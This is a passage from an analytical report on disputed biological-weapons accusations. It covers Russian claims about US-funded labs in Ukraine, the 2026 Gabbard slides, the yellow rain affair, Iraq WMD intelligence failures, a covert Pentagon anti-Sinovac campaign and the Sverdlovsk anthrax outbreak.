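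Similar stories soon appeared about Ukraine. In October 2013 an online article attacked plans for a high-security laboratory at Merefa, near Kharkiv. The writer claimed that the Pentagon was building a worldwide network to ship other countries' germ collections to an American weapons programme. Another article, in November 2014, traced the Ukrainian work to the Orange Revolution, which kept a pro-Russian candidate from the presidency in 2004. Both writers presented the laboratories as a ring around Russia.

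Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, a Bulgarian journalist who had written at length about the Lugar Center, supplied documents through her articles, which reproduced charts and papers that later appeared in Russia's official case. Zanders thinks some of these documents may have come from a disease-control station in Crimea that had received European aid before Russia seized the peninsula.

Another source to come to light more recently is John Mark Dougan, a former sheriff's deputy from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation in the independent Russian outlet The Insider, drew on his hacked messages. According to Raw Story's *Hacked chats show Kremlin-linked defector bragging Gabbard 'confirmed' his biolabs claims* (2026), Dougan published his own "investigation" of the laboratories in 2021, and Russia's Defence Ministry repeated it almost word for word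 in March 2022. Dougan has long said that he works independently of the Russian government, but The Insider reported that Russian intelligence services coordinated much of his work. If so, the ministry may have been repeating material from its own side, much as the KGB cited the *Patriot* letter that it had probably written.

### March 2022

The charge became a reason for war in 2022. Lentzos recounts in *Biological weapon allegations* that on 4 February, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping issued a joint statement calling American biological activities a serious threat to both their countries. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded, a Twitter thread claimed that the real targets were "US biolabs in Ukraine". According to Fortune (2022), the conspiracy website Infowars soon amplified the claim, and many of the accounts spreading it cited Russian state outlets.

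Russia's government adopted the charge on 6 March, when the Defence Ministry announced that its troops had found evidence of an "emergency clean-up" by Ukraine to remove traces of a Pentagon-financed military biological programme. The next day it spoke of a network of 30 laboratories. On 10 March Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who presented most of the claims, gave a long briefing in Moscow with slides and documents, and on 11 March Russia took the matter to the UN Security Council. Its dossier eventually ran to more than 300 pages. By 13 May the Russian ambassador to the UN was telling the Council that the laboratories had posed a real threat to Russia and helped to justify the invasion.

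A Chinese government spokesman said that the Russian operation had "uncovered the secret of the U.S. labs". Reason reports that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and the podcaster Steve Bannon took up the claim in the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. But her office had no mandate or resources to investigate, which made her statement less reassuring than it sounded, and Russia's ambassador exploited that weakness.

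### How ordinary papers became evidence

Russia said that it had captured many of its documents in Ukrainian laboratories and that they were classified. They looked secret because they contained project names, sums of money and lists of American contractors. But many had been freely available for years on the websites of the US embassy in Kyiv and of a science centre there that funded former weapons experts. Members of Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings. The United States had described such projects in its reports to the other members of the BWC, and Ukraine had submitted papers to them about its disease surveillance as early as 2004. It was mainly Russia's claim of secrecy that made ordinary records, such as a budget line for a veterinary laboratory, seem alarming.

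There was also a real "emergency clean-up", in which Ukrainian scientists destroyed germs in the first days of the war. According to Zanders, they acted on the advice of the World Health Organization, because shelling or untrained soldiers could have released the germs. Russian officials said the scientists were destroying evidence. If the scientists had kept the samples, Russian troops could have displayed those instead, so neither choice would have protected the laboratories from the charge.

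At the formal consultative meeting of BWC members in September 2022, Russia argued that the germ collections made no sense for public health because they had little to do with the diseases common in Ukraine. But a collection limited to common diseases would do little to help spot an unusual outbreak, natural or deliberate. Russia also presented an American patent that it said could have uses in germ warfare. Patents are public, and a patent shows only that somebody described an invention, not that anyone built it or sent it to Ukraine. Russia's third item was a Turkish-made Bayraktar drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol.

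The effect of Russia's charge depended on presenting together a drone that can spray, laboratories that hold germs, and funding from the Pentagon. A listener may infer that these formed a weapons programme, but Russia did not produce a plan, an order, a filled weapon or a production line to connect them. By Lentzos's count, Russia was the only state at the meeting to directly allege a breach, although eight others said it had raised questions worth answering.

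### Why the answers fell behind

A Russian general could make a new claim in one briefing, but an American or Ukrainian official answering it had to find the contract, identify the laboratory, ask what the scientists had done there and clear the reply for release. The Pentagon published a fact sheet on its programme in Ukraine on 11 March 2022 (linked from DTRA's *CRS Ukraine Factsheet*). By then Russia had gone from alleging one clean-up to alleging a network of 30 laboratories, and had taken the charge to a Security Council meeting.

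The subject of Russia's claims also kept changing. On 16 July 2022 the Defence Ministry said it had papers showing biological research in Ukraine since at least 2011, and that some civilian laboratories had another purpose. Later it added claims about mosquitoes and new diseases, according to Kyiv Post. At the September meeting Ukraine and the United States replied to the points they had received in advance, while Russia's delegates raised others. In August 2023, at talks on strengthening the treaty, Russia submitted another paper of questions and said there was no limit on how often a state could start the complaint process.

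Russia could therefore always say that some questions were still open, however good each answer was. China made this argument when it supported Russia's request for an investigation, saying that the questions "were not fully answered". Zanders adds that people may vaguely remember a story after someone has debunked it, and that this can be enough to revive suspicion years later.

Late in 2024, researchers at the Atlantic Council's DFRLab also noticed a surge of similar claims about Moldova and African countries. DFRLab's *Cross-platform multilingual campaign amplifies biolabs conspiracy targeting US and Armenia* (2025) describes an article claiming that smugglers carried a virus from Turkey into Armenia and gave it to an American military attaché. Armenia was then moving away from Russia and towards the European Union, as Georgia and Ukraine had been when the accusations against them began.

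### The American release of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the charge gained unexpected support from Tulsi Gabbard, who was about to leave office as US Director of National Intelligence. She announced that months of searching had uncovered American funding for "more than 120 biolabs in over 30 countries", including Ukraine. In her office's press release, *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), she said that officials in the Biden administration and health professionals such as Anthony Fauci had lied about the laboratories' existence and threatened those who tried to expose it. She also said that some of the laboratories had done dangerous gain-of-function research with little oversight.

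The evidence was a file of four slides, ODNI's *BIOLAB Slides* (2026), which Gabbard had declassified on 23 April.

- The first slide is a partly redacted assessment of a veterinary institute in Kharkiv. The analysts wrote that the institute "probably houses at least some dangerous pathogens" and was exposed to Russian information operations, seizure or damage, as EurAsian Times quotes them. They also recorded that Russia had accused the United States of weapons work in a basement there.
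- The second has the heading "Over 40 Labs Built and Supported". It lists germs from anthrax and plague to Ebola, refers to "BW pathogens" (BW stands for biological weapons) left from Soviet times, and mentions American safety training.
- The third gives the cost of four laboratories, between $1.7 million and $3.5 million each, with their contractors and their permits to handle germs. For two of the permits it cites an embassy website.
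- The fourth is a diagram of a "web of connections" between Ukrainian laboratories and what it calls the American "BW defense industry". It adds that the United States paid a Ukrainian scientist to study the genomes of bird flu and other viruses.

*The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), a fact-check for the Irish news site The Journal, noted that the slides never mention 120 laboratories, 30 countries or gain-of-function research. Raymond also wrote that they do not mention American funding, but the third slide has a column for it. NTD noted that officials offered no information about laboratories outside Ukraine. The slides contain no evidence of weapons work, and Gabbard did not allege any in her press release.

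### The case for Gabbard

On 13 March 2022, Gabbard, by then a former member of Congress, posted a video about "25 to 30 U.S.-funded biolabs in Ukraine" and called for a ceasefire around them until the sites were secured and the germs destroyed. Senator Mitt Romney replied that she was "parroting false Russian propaganda" and that her "treasonous lies may well cost lives". Some later accounts, including one in The Insider, say she claimed in 2022 that the laboratories were developing weapons. Reason, which is critical of her case, found that she did not say this outright, though she hinted at gain-of-function work. Gabbard has said that she was worried about the laboratories' security and was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

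Fox News' *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified data on US-funded foreign biolabs* reports that during that earlier dispute, Gabbard's supporters argued that critics were unfairly dismissing legitimate questions about what the laboratories did and who oversaw them. In 2026 Gabbard argued that the records supported concerns that others had dismissed as misinformation. Welborn (2026), writing on the conservative site HotAir, gave a verdict on the story in the headline, *Actually, Yes*.

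Her supporters have a point about 2022. The United States did help fund the laboratories, some of the germs were dangerous, and the World Health Organization shared the fear that fighting could release them. Romney's reply did not separate these facts from Russia's claim about weapons. Citizens who asked what was in a laboratory near the front line deserved an answer, even if Russian broadcasters were asking the same question.

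The charge of a cover-up is much weaker. The State Department explained the programme publicly in April 2020. In a statement quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia*, American officials wrote that they were working with Ukraine "to consolidate and secure pathogens and toxins of security concern". The page went offline under the Trump administration. A declassified slide about the laboratories also cites an embassy website, which would be strange if their existence were a secret.

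### The specialists' reply

The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the university biodefence programme that Gregory Koblentz directs, called the release an echo of Russian disinformation. Al Mauroni, a former Pentagon biodefence official, called it a "nothing burger". The newsletter pointed out that none of the four slides came from an intelligence assessment that analysts had completed and approved. One was a draft memo with blacked-out comments still in the margins, and another had a badly inaccurate map.

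The newsletter also repeated a finding by Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, that the last two slides came directly from a Russian briefing. According to Militarnyi's *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Caught Repeating Russian Propaganda*, Loomer alleged that somebody had added the intelligence office's logo to Russian graphics. DisinfoWatch, a group that tracks foreign disinformation, was more cautious and said that the fourth slide "may" reuse a graphic from Russia's 2022 submission to the Security Council. Loomer herself traced that slide to a working document of Black & Veatch, the American engineering company that built several of the laboratories. The material was not new, and because Russia had circulated similar company papers, Gabbard's staff could have taken the graphic from Russia or from the company's own files.

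The specialists' main argument doesn't depend on where the graphics came from. DisinfoWatch distinguishes between biological research facilities, American help with their safety, and the production of weapons. The facilities and the American help are real, and the slides document parts of both, but there is still no credible public evidence of weapons production. The wording of the slides nevertheless suggests it, because they use the odd names "BW pathogens" for stored samples and "BW defense industry" for a group of partners that includes the World Health Organization and several universities.

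The first slide also fits poorly with the rest. In it, American intelligence analysts had warned that Russia would use the Kharkiv institute for propaganda. Their director then published the warning with a press release that Russia could use for the same purpose.

### Russia claims vindication

Moscow responded within days. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said, "This is exactly what the (Russian) Defense Ministry and I have repeatedly spoken about." On 19 June Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops, said that others had dismissed Russia's claims as disinformation but that the American documents had changed the situation. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that the Defence Ministry treated the release as further evidence that Ukraine had broken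 the BWC. Rtishchev also announced more captured documents. He said they pointed to military research on dangerous germs, and claimed that some of the work had been closed to Ukrainian staff.

This could count as vindication only if the original charge was weakened. In March 2022 Belarusian television, following the Russian Defence Ministry, told viewers that Ukrainian laboratories were developing components of biological weapons. The Belarusian Investigative Center's *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June* compares the broadcasts and shows that in 2026 Belarusian media acted as if the dispute had been about whether the laboratories existed. The Russian state outlet RT instead claimed more than the slides did, saying that some of the laboratories had done gain-of-function research.

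Matryoshka, a covert Russian network of fake profiles, joined in with at least six videos carrying the logos of real news organisations, according to The Insider's *Kremlin bots respond with disinfo*. One, a fake Deutsche Welle report, accused France of testing drugs on Ukrainian orphans. The network also forged a *Guardian* front page with the headline "Everything we refer to as Russian disinformation turns out to be true". The researchers who track Matryoshka counted the fakes it published, not how many people saw or believed them.

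Dougan also saw the release as a success. On 13 June he wrote, "You see Tulsi Gabbard confirmed my biolabs findings?" to a man whom The Insider identified as his handler in the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The message, which became public in November 2026, does not show that Dougan or his handlers had any part in the release.

### What had officials denied?

Gabbard and RT both relied on the idea that Washington had once denied the laboratories existed. Gabbard's press release refers to powerful people "claiming that they do not exist" without quoting anyone who said so. But on 8 March 2022, two days after Russia's announcement, the senior State Department official Victoria Nuland told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that Washington feared Russian troops might seize them. According to DisinfoWatch, the United States acknowledges the research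 facilities but denies that it owned or ran weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

The blunter denials came from people who condensed that position. On 25 February 2022 PolitiFact ran the headline "There are no US-run biolabs in Ukraine, contrary to social media posts". The headline is accurate because Ukraine runs the laboratories, but a hurried reader could easily overlook the word "run" and conclude that there were no laboratories. That reader would then feel deceived on learning that the United States had paid for dozens.

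In June 2022, the Pentagon published what is now the Department of War's *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*. It described American support for 46 "peaceful Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities, and disease diagnostic sites", which was nothing new. Three days later, the website Gateway Pundit announced that the Pentagon "Finally Comes Clean". Science Feedback records that Ben Swann, a former RT employee, told followers that the Pentagon "finally admits" to the laboratories. Readers would take this old fact for a confession only if they believed that somebody had denied it.

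Officials would therefore have done better to begin every reply by describing the laboratories: how many there were, who ran them, what they kept and why the Pentagon paid. They could then have denied any weapons work. Such a reply takes longer, and it would not have stopped Russia, which made its charge two years after the State Department publicly described the programme. But it would have left people with much less to present as confirmation in 2026.

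## Have Western governments raised false or misleading alarms too?

The United States was accused in the Korean, AIDS and Ukrainian campaigns, but it has also made false charges. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union and its allies of poisoning villagers in South-East Asia, on evidence that later tests failed to support. In 2002 and 2003 it joined Britain in warning of Iraqi weapons stocks that no longer existed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US military used fake social media accounts to make people distrust a Chinese vaccine.

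### Yellow rain: the refugees and the toxins

On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of a new kind of weapon made from fungal poisons. He said the Soviet Union had supplied the poisons to its allies in Laos and Cambodia, and that Soviet forces had used them in Afghanistan. If true, this would have been the first military use of toxins and a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

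During the Vietnam War, the CIA recruited an army among the Hmong, a highland people of Laos. After winning in 1975, the communists attacked the remaining Hmong fighters and their villages, and tens of thousands of people fled to Thailand. Many of the refugees said that aircraft had dropped a yellow substance that sounded like rain on the roofs, left sticky spots on leaves and made people vomit blood. Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese army in Cambodia told similar stories. Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, counts 260 alleged attacks and at least 6,500 reported deaths in Laos by December 1981. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of the Hmong army.

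American interviewers did little to separate what people had seen from what they had heard from others. When four US Army specialists visited the camps in October 1979, their interpreters chose only refugees who said they had witnessed an attack. The questionnaire presupposed an attack and included the question "Where were you when it happened?" These details come from *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, was the leading critic of the charge. Many refugees also had reason to please the interviewers because they hoped cooperating would help them win asylum.

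The symptoms did not fit any known chemical weapon, and Army chemists found none in the samples. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, an Army toxicologist, noticed that the symptoms resembled poisoning by *trichothecenes*, toxins made by moulds that grow on grain. Officials sent leaves and stems from Cambodia to Chester Mirocha, a plant pathologist at the University of Minnesota, who found three trichothecenes in them and none in a comparison sample from outside the alleged attack zone. A chemist at Rutgers University then found trichothecenes in a sample obtained by ABC News, along with a synthetic compound that might have helped spread them. In February 1982 the American intelligence agencies called the case "thoroughly convincing", but conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role.

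### Bee droppings

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, examined a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials confirmed this. Watson called the substance a "very clever, clever mixture," and the officials said the Soviets must have added the pollen to carry the toxin into people's lungs.

Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which would be odd for something made in a Soviet factory and sprayed from a tank. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, said the spots were bee droppings after hearing them described over the telephone.

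In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert saw wild honeybees leave their nests near Chiang Mai. The bees flew too high to be easily seen and dropped hundreds of thousands of spots of yellow excrement over an acre or more. A month later, an official American team went to look for such showers, and two of its members were caught in one. In 1976, villagers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had mistaken a fall of bee droppings for poison from aircraft, as the Hmong did.

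Bee droppings are not known to harm anyone, so the charge now depended on the toxins, which other laboratories could not find. According to Meselson and Robinson, the US Army's own chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and neither did Swedish and French defence laboratories in their tests. The Army and Porton Down both tested portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had measured the most toxin. The Minnesota laboratory had worked for years with much larger amounts of the same toxins, so traces left on its equipment could have produced false positives.

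Supporters of the charge answered that the toxins had decayed during months of storage. A Navy researcher found that trichothecenes react with plant material and vanish from leaf surfaces within a week. But decay was also a problem for the blood samples, because refugees usually gave blood weeks after the alleged exposure. Army experiments on monkeys later suggested that a blood test for the toxin's main breakdown product is useful for only about six hours.

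### What the government did with the bad news

From November 1983 to October 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments worked in Thailand, checking the earlier testimony. One man had said he saw six people die in chemical attacks. When the team asked how he knew so much about a village far from where he was fighting, he said others had told him. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, said he had never seen one. The team also investigated 36 suspected attacks in seven months and found no clear medical evidence of any. In November 1985 it reported that the information from the Hmong was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions.

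The government never acknowledged these findings, and critics learned of them only through freedom of information requests. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration repeated the charge in its reports to Congress from 1984 to 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*). A State Department spokesman said that speculation about a natural cause "only serves to divert serious attention from the real issues" (The Harvard Crimson, *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*).

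In 1991 Robert Gates, then nominated to head the CIA, admitted that the claim about Afghanistan had been "false". At the same hearings Melvin Goodman, a former CIA division chief, accused the agency of distorting its analysis of yellow rain for political reasons. The United States has never withdrawn the charge about Laos and Cambodia.

### The case that some attacks took place

In 2007 Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, re-examined the question using 8,529 pages of newly declassified documents. They concluded that someone had used lethal chemicals or toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan, but could not identify the agent or who had used it. They found records of 766 alleged attacks. For 1979 to 1982, more than 60 per cent of the refugees' reports agreed with other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. They also argued that victims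 in three distant countries described similar symptoms, and that bee droppings cannot explain attacks in Afghanistan, where showers of them are unknown, or the many reports of gas that was not yellow.

They divided the evidence into twelve blocks and ranked each for reliability and for how well it supported three explanations: deliberate attack, natural causes and fabrication. On a scale from 0 to 10, deliberate attack averaged 7.64, natural causes 5.42 and fabrication 3. These numbers are less exact than they look, because the researchers chose the rankings themselves and acknowledge that a researcher's bias could greatly affect the outcome. Several blocks also rest largely on the same testimony. The attack data, the Hmong interviews and the comparison with battles all draw partly on what refugees told American officials, so one unreliable set of interviews could raise the score several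 times.

The match between reported poison attacks and battles is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the Hmong were under attack and a refugee who blamed an illness on poison would often have been near a real air raid. The joint team found that three families who had lived ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an alleged attack to within four months.

The two sides even disagree about what is in the files. Katz and Singer write that 26 of 146 alleged victims tested positive for trichothecenes and that every comparison sample tested negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 military intelligence report that lists 24 positives among 146 people it identifies as comparison subjects. The matching totals suggest that these may be the same 146 people, mislabelled in one of the accounts. If the 1987 report is right, people who had never been near an attack tested positive, so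 the blood results don't prove that any attack took place.

In *Ignorance as Bias*, Hillmer and Yang (2017) take no side on whether the attacks happened but object to treating the bee explanation as settled. They cite Eng Yang, a Hmong man who told the American radio programme *Radiolab* in 2012 that his people harvested honey and knew what bee droppings looked like. The programme did not translate this remark, and it left out Katz's research. Hillmer and Yang also argue that watching bees produce yellow spots in Thailand does not show what fell on villages in Laos. They are right, but the evidence for bees also includes the yellow spots that refugees and soldiers handed in as poison, which laboratories in six countries found indistinguishable from bee droppings. When Meselson and the official team showed refugees fresh droppings on leaves, the refugees identified them as the poison.

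A lesser charge, that Vietnamese or Laotian forces used an irritant rather than a toxin, is harder to rule out. Tucker suggests they may have used an unidentified one, since a declassified American memorandum from 1969 describes four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces appeared to use an irritant against US troops. Meselson and Robinson also accept that soldiers used riot-control agents such as tear gas. But although refugees collected many yellow spots, nobody ever recovered a shell, rocket or bomb containing a toxin.

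Yellow rain therefore began as a mistaken alarm. Frightened people misread something natural, officials asked them leading questions, and one laboratory seemed to confirm their answers. By 1986 the government's own investigators had undermined the charge, but the government kept repeating it. It isn't clear how many of the officials who approved the later reports had read the investigators' telegrams.

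### Tucker's lessons

Tucker drew lessons from the yellow rain affair for judging whether a state has broken an arms treaty. Investigators should agree on their methods before a crisis, record who has handled each sample, and have independent laboratories repeat the tests. They should not work for officials with a stake in the answer. In this case, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of cheating on arms control and also ran the investigation. Laos and Vietnam made matters worse by refusing to let a United Nations team visit the alleged attack sites.

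Tucker argued that how much proof an accuser needs depends on what it wants to do. A charge that is more likely true than not may be enough to voice concern or ask for an inspection. To ask other countries for sanctions, the accuser should come close to the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, told Tucker that "the world is not a courtroom" and that waiting for certainty could have cost thousands of lives. Tucker accepted that governments must sometimes act on incomplete evidence, but argued that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of careful work, not from sloppiness.

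Tucker also warned that politicians tend to drop the caveats from intelligence reports, and urged governments to release the evidence behind a serious charge even if this does some harm to their secret sources. The article appeared in spring 2001, two years before the invasion of Iraq.

### Iraq: the claims

Western governments had good reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and had hidden a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995. The inspectors left in December 1998, and for almost four years nobody could check the suspected sites.

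In September 2002 the British government published a dossier claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and could deploy some of them within 45 minutes of an order. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing such weapons. The following month, American intelligence agencies told Congress in a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq had an active germ-weapons programme, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and had probably stockpiled between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented much of this case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, and the invasion began on 20 March.

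After the war, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and that its nuclear programme had been decaying since then. American troops did find about 5,000 chemical shells and bombs over the next few years, but these were leftovers from before 1991, often corroded, not the stocks the two governments had described.

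### Curveball and the tubes

Much of the germ-weapons case depended on Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans codenamed "Curveball". He reached Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had helped build germ factories on lorries. The Germans passed on about a hundred reports but did not let American officers question him. Powell described him to the Security Council as an eyewitness, although some CIA officers had already expressed doubts about him. In May 2002 the Pentagon's intelligence agency had called another source on the mobile factories a fabricator, but analysts kept using that source's information.

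Curveball claimed he was present at a fatal accident in one of the factories in 1998, but travel records later showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. The CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein. American officials had passed on his invented story about mobile factories because most of them believed it.

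Iraq tried to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, and Western agencies intercepted a shipment in Jordan in 2001, but US agencies disputed what the tubes were for. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were a poor fit for a centrifuge, but they matched the size and alloy of those Iraq already used in 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the specialists.

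Powell told the Security Council that there was a dispute but said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. He did not say that the government's own centrifuge specialists were among the dissenters. IAEA inspectors looked into the rocket programme, and on 7 March 2003, thirteen days before the invasion, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no evidence of any other use for the tubes.

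### What the Iraq inquiries concluded

The official inquiries blamed bad intelligence for the false belief but disagreed about how politicians had used it. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the agencies had overstated most of their main judgements or lacked evidence for them. It blamed "group think" and found no sign that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though some Democratic members disagreed on that point. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called the agencies "dead wrong". It too found no analyst who had changed a judgement under pressure, but described a climate that discouraged doubt. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

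The Senate committee examined that question in a June 2008 report, which most of its Republican members opposed. The majority found that many of the administration's statements about weapons had matched the intelligence of the time, but that officials had often left out the agencies' doubts and disagreements. It also found that the intelligence had not supported officials' suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

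In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found no deliberate distortion. But Butler thought the dossier had gone to the "outer limits" of the intelligence and should not have included the 45-minute claim without saying what kind of weapon it meant. The intelligence concerned battlefield weapons, but some newspapers had reported that British bases in Cyprus were in range. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified", but found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

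Most of the people who raised the alarm seem to have believed that the weapons existed, so on that point it counts as mistaken. But it was misleading about the strength of the evidence, and officials can't easily plead ignorance, because the caveats were in documents they had been given. The four kinds of alarm describe what a sender believes about the hazard, so they don't cover a sender who believes in the hazard but exaggerates the evidence for it.

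### The campaign against Sinovac

The last case was a covert influence operation. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes how the US military posed as ordinary Filipinos online to attack Chinese medical aid, including Sinovac's vaccine. The campaign targeted a medicine rather than alleging a weapon, but it used the same fear of hidden harm from a rival state.

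Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation. Most dated from the summer of 2020 and used a slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post called Chinese protective equipment, masks and vaccine "FAKE". Another, from July 2020, said nobody should trust China because both Covid and the vaccine came from there. The vaccine reached the Philippines eight months later. In Central Asia and the Middle East, a parallel campaign told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin, which Sinovac denied.

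Soldiers and contractors ran the Pentagon's anti-vaccine accounts from an air base in Tampa, Florida. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded special operations forces in the Pacific, had pressed for the campaign. At least six senior State Department officials objected but could not stop it, because a secret 2019 order let commanders bypass diplomats when running such operations against China and Russia. Facebook warned the Pentagon in summer 2020 that the accounts were easy to spot and were spreading misinformation. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, though some posts continued through April.

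A senior officer involved told Reuters that they had been looking at "how we could drag China through the mud", not at public health. Another person involved said that the United States had done poorly at sharing its own vaccines, so all it could do was disparage China's. A Pentagon spokeswoman pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading Covid. Chinese officials had suggested that the virus came from Fort Detrick, the base the KGB had named in its AIDS story.

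According to *PH reaches out to shed light on US' alleged anti-vax campaign*, the first American statement to reach Manila neither confirmed nor denied the campaign. Reuters' *US admits to Philippines it made 'missteps' in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) then reported on an unpublished document of 25 June 2024, in which the Pentagon admitted questioning Sinovac's safety and effectiveness to Filipino audiences, conceded "some missteps" and said the messages had stopped in August 2021. A Pentagon spokesman still denied that the military was responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted, but would not say whether contractors were.

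The campaign comes closest to an invented alarm. In 2020 the vaccine was still in trials, so the people writing the posts could not have known whether it was safe. They called it fake anyway, and the officers' accounts suggest they did not much care. The World Health Organization later approved it, although it proved less effective than the main American vaccines.

### Did it keep people from getting vaccinated?

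Nobody has measured how many people the campaign discouraged from getting vaccinated. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused.

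But distrust had other causes too. In 2017 the maker of a new dengue vaccine disclosed that it could make later infections worse in some children, after schools had given it on a large scale. Vaccination rates fell sharply, and confidence seemed to be recovering only by 2020, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. Many Filipinos also resented China over its claims in the South China Sea. *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* found that the main barrier to vaccination was still access and distribution, not reluctance.

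*Interrogating COVID-19 vaccine intent in the Philippines* reports on an online survey from January 2021 that drew almost 7,200 replies, mostly from the region around Manila. In it, 85 per cent of respondents lacked confidence in a Chinese vaccine, while 83 per cent had confidence in an American or European one. The gap fits the campaign's aims, but the posts had already been running for months, and there is no comparable survey from before they began. Researchers could still look for an effect by comparing vaccination rates in places where many people saw the posts with rates in similar places where few did, but they would need the platforms' records.

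### Can outsiders tell a mistake from a lie?

Outsiders can rarely tell at the time whether a government's alarm is false or misleading. Even inquiries with access to secret papers did not fully settle how strong Blair or the White House believed the evidence on Iraq to be. What is known about yellow rain comes largely from telegrams that the government released years later, and the Sinovac campaign came to light because former officials talked. A Filipino who read one of the campaign's posts in 2020 could not have known that the US military was behind it.

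An accuser's response to evidence against its claim is easier to see than its honesty. By 1984 the United States had no good answer to the pollen findings but kept making the charge. In March 2003 the inspectors' conclusion about the tubes was public, and the United States did not change its case. Neither response proves dishonesty, but a foreign government could have given the charges less weight because of both.

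An honest accuser who is often wrong can be as poor a guide as a liar for a government deciding whether to believe the next alarm. The likelihood ratio depends on how often the accuser raises an alarm when there is no hazard, whether by lying or by mistake. The distinction matters more for deciding which alarms to doubt, because a liar's false alarms should cluster where the liar has something to gain, while honest mistakes should cluster where the evidence is hard to check, such as reports from a single defector or tests by a single laboratory. An honest accuser can also reduce its mistakes by changing its methods.

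After Iraq, American intelligence agencies adopted standards in 2007 that require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and state their uncertainty. Other governments can ask to see whether a new warning meets those standards. The Pentagon also tightened its rules after the Sinovac campaign and again requires commanders to work with American diplomats. But it did not give up secret propaganda, and in February 2024 it awarded a further $493 million for such services to the contractor that had worked on the campaign.

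## Have true warnings been dismissed as propaganda?

In March 1980, eighteen months before its charge about yellow rain, the United States asked the Soviet Union to explain an outbreak of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory. They were right, but proving it took another fourteen years, and for much of that time some respected Western scientists thought the Soviet explanation was plausible.

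### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the story first appeared in October 1979 in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. A few months later the paper added that an explosion at a secret military site had killed about a thousand people the previous April. American analysts went back through satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

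Some of the American case was wrong. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA cited as evidence that the Soviets had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, but researchers who later visited the city found that soldiers had played little part in the medical response. Unofficial estimates of the deaths ran as high as 2,000, but the true number was probably about 70. People involved in the Soviet programme later blamed a filter that maintenance staff had failed to replace, not an explosion.

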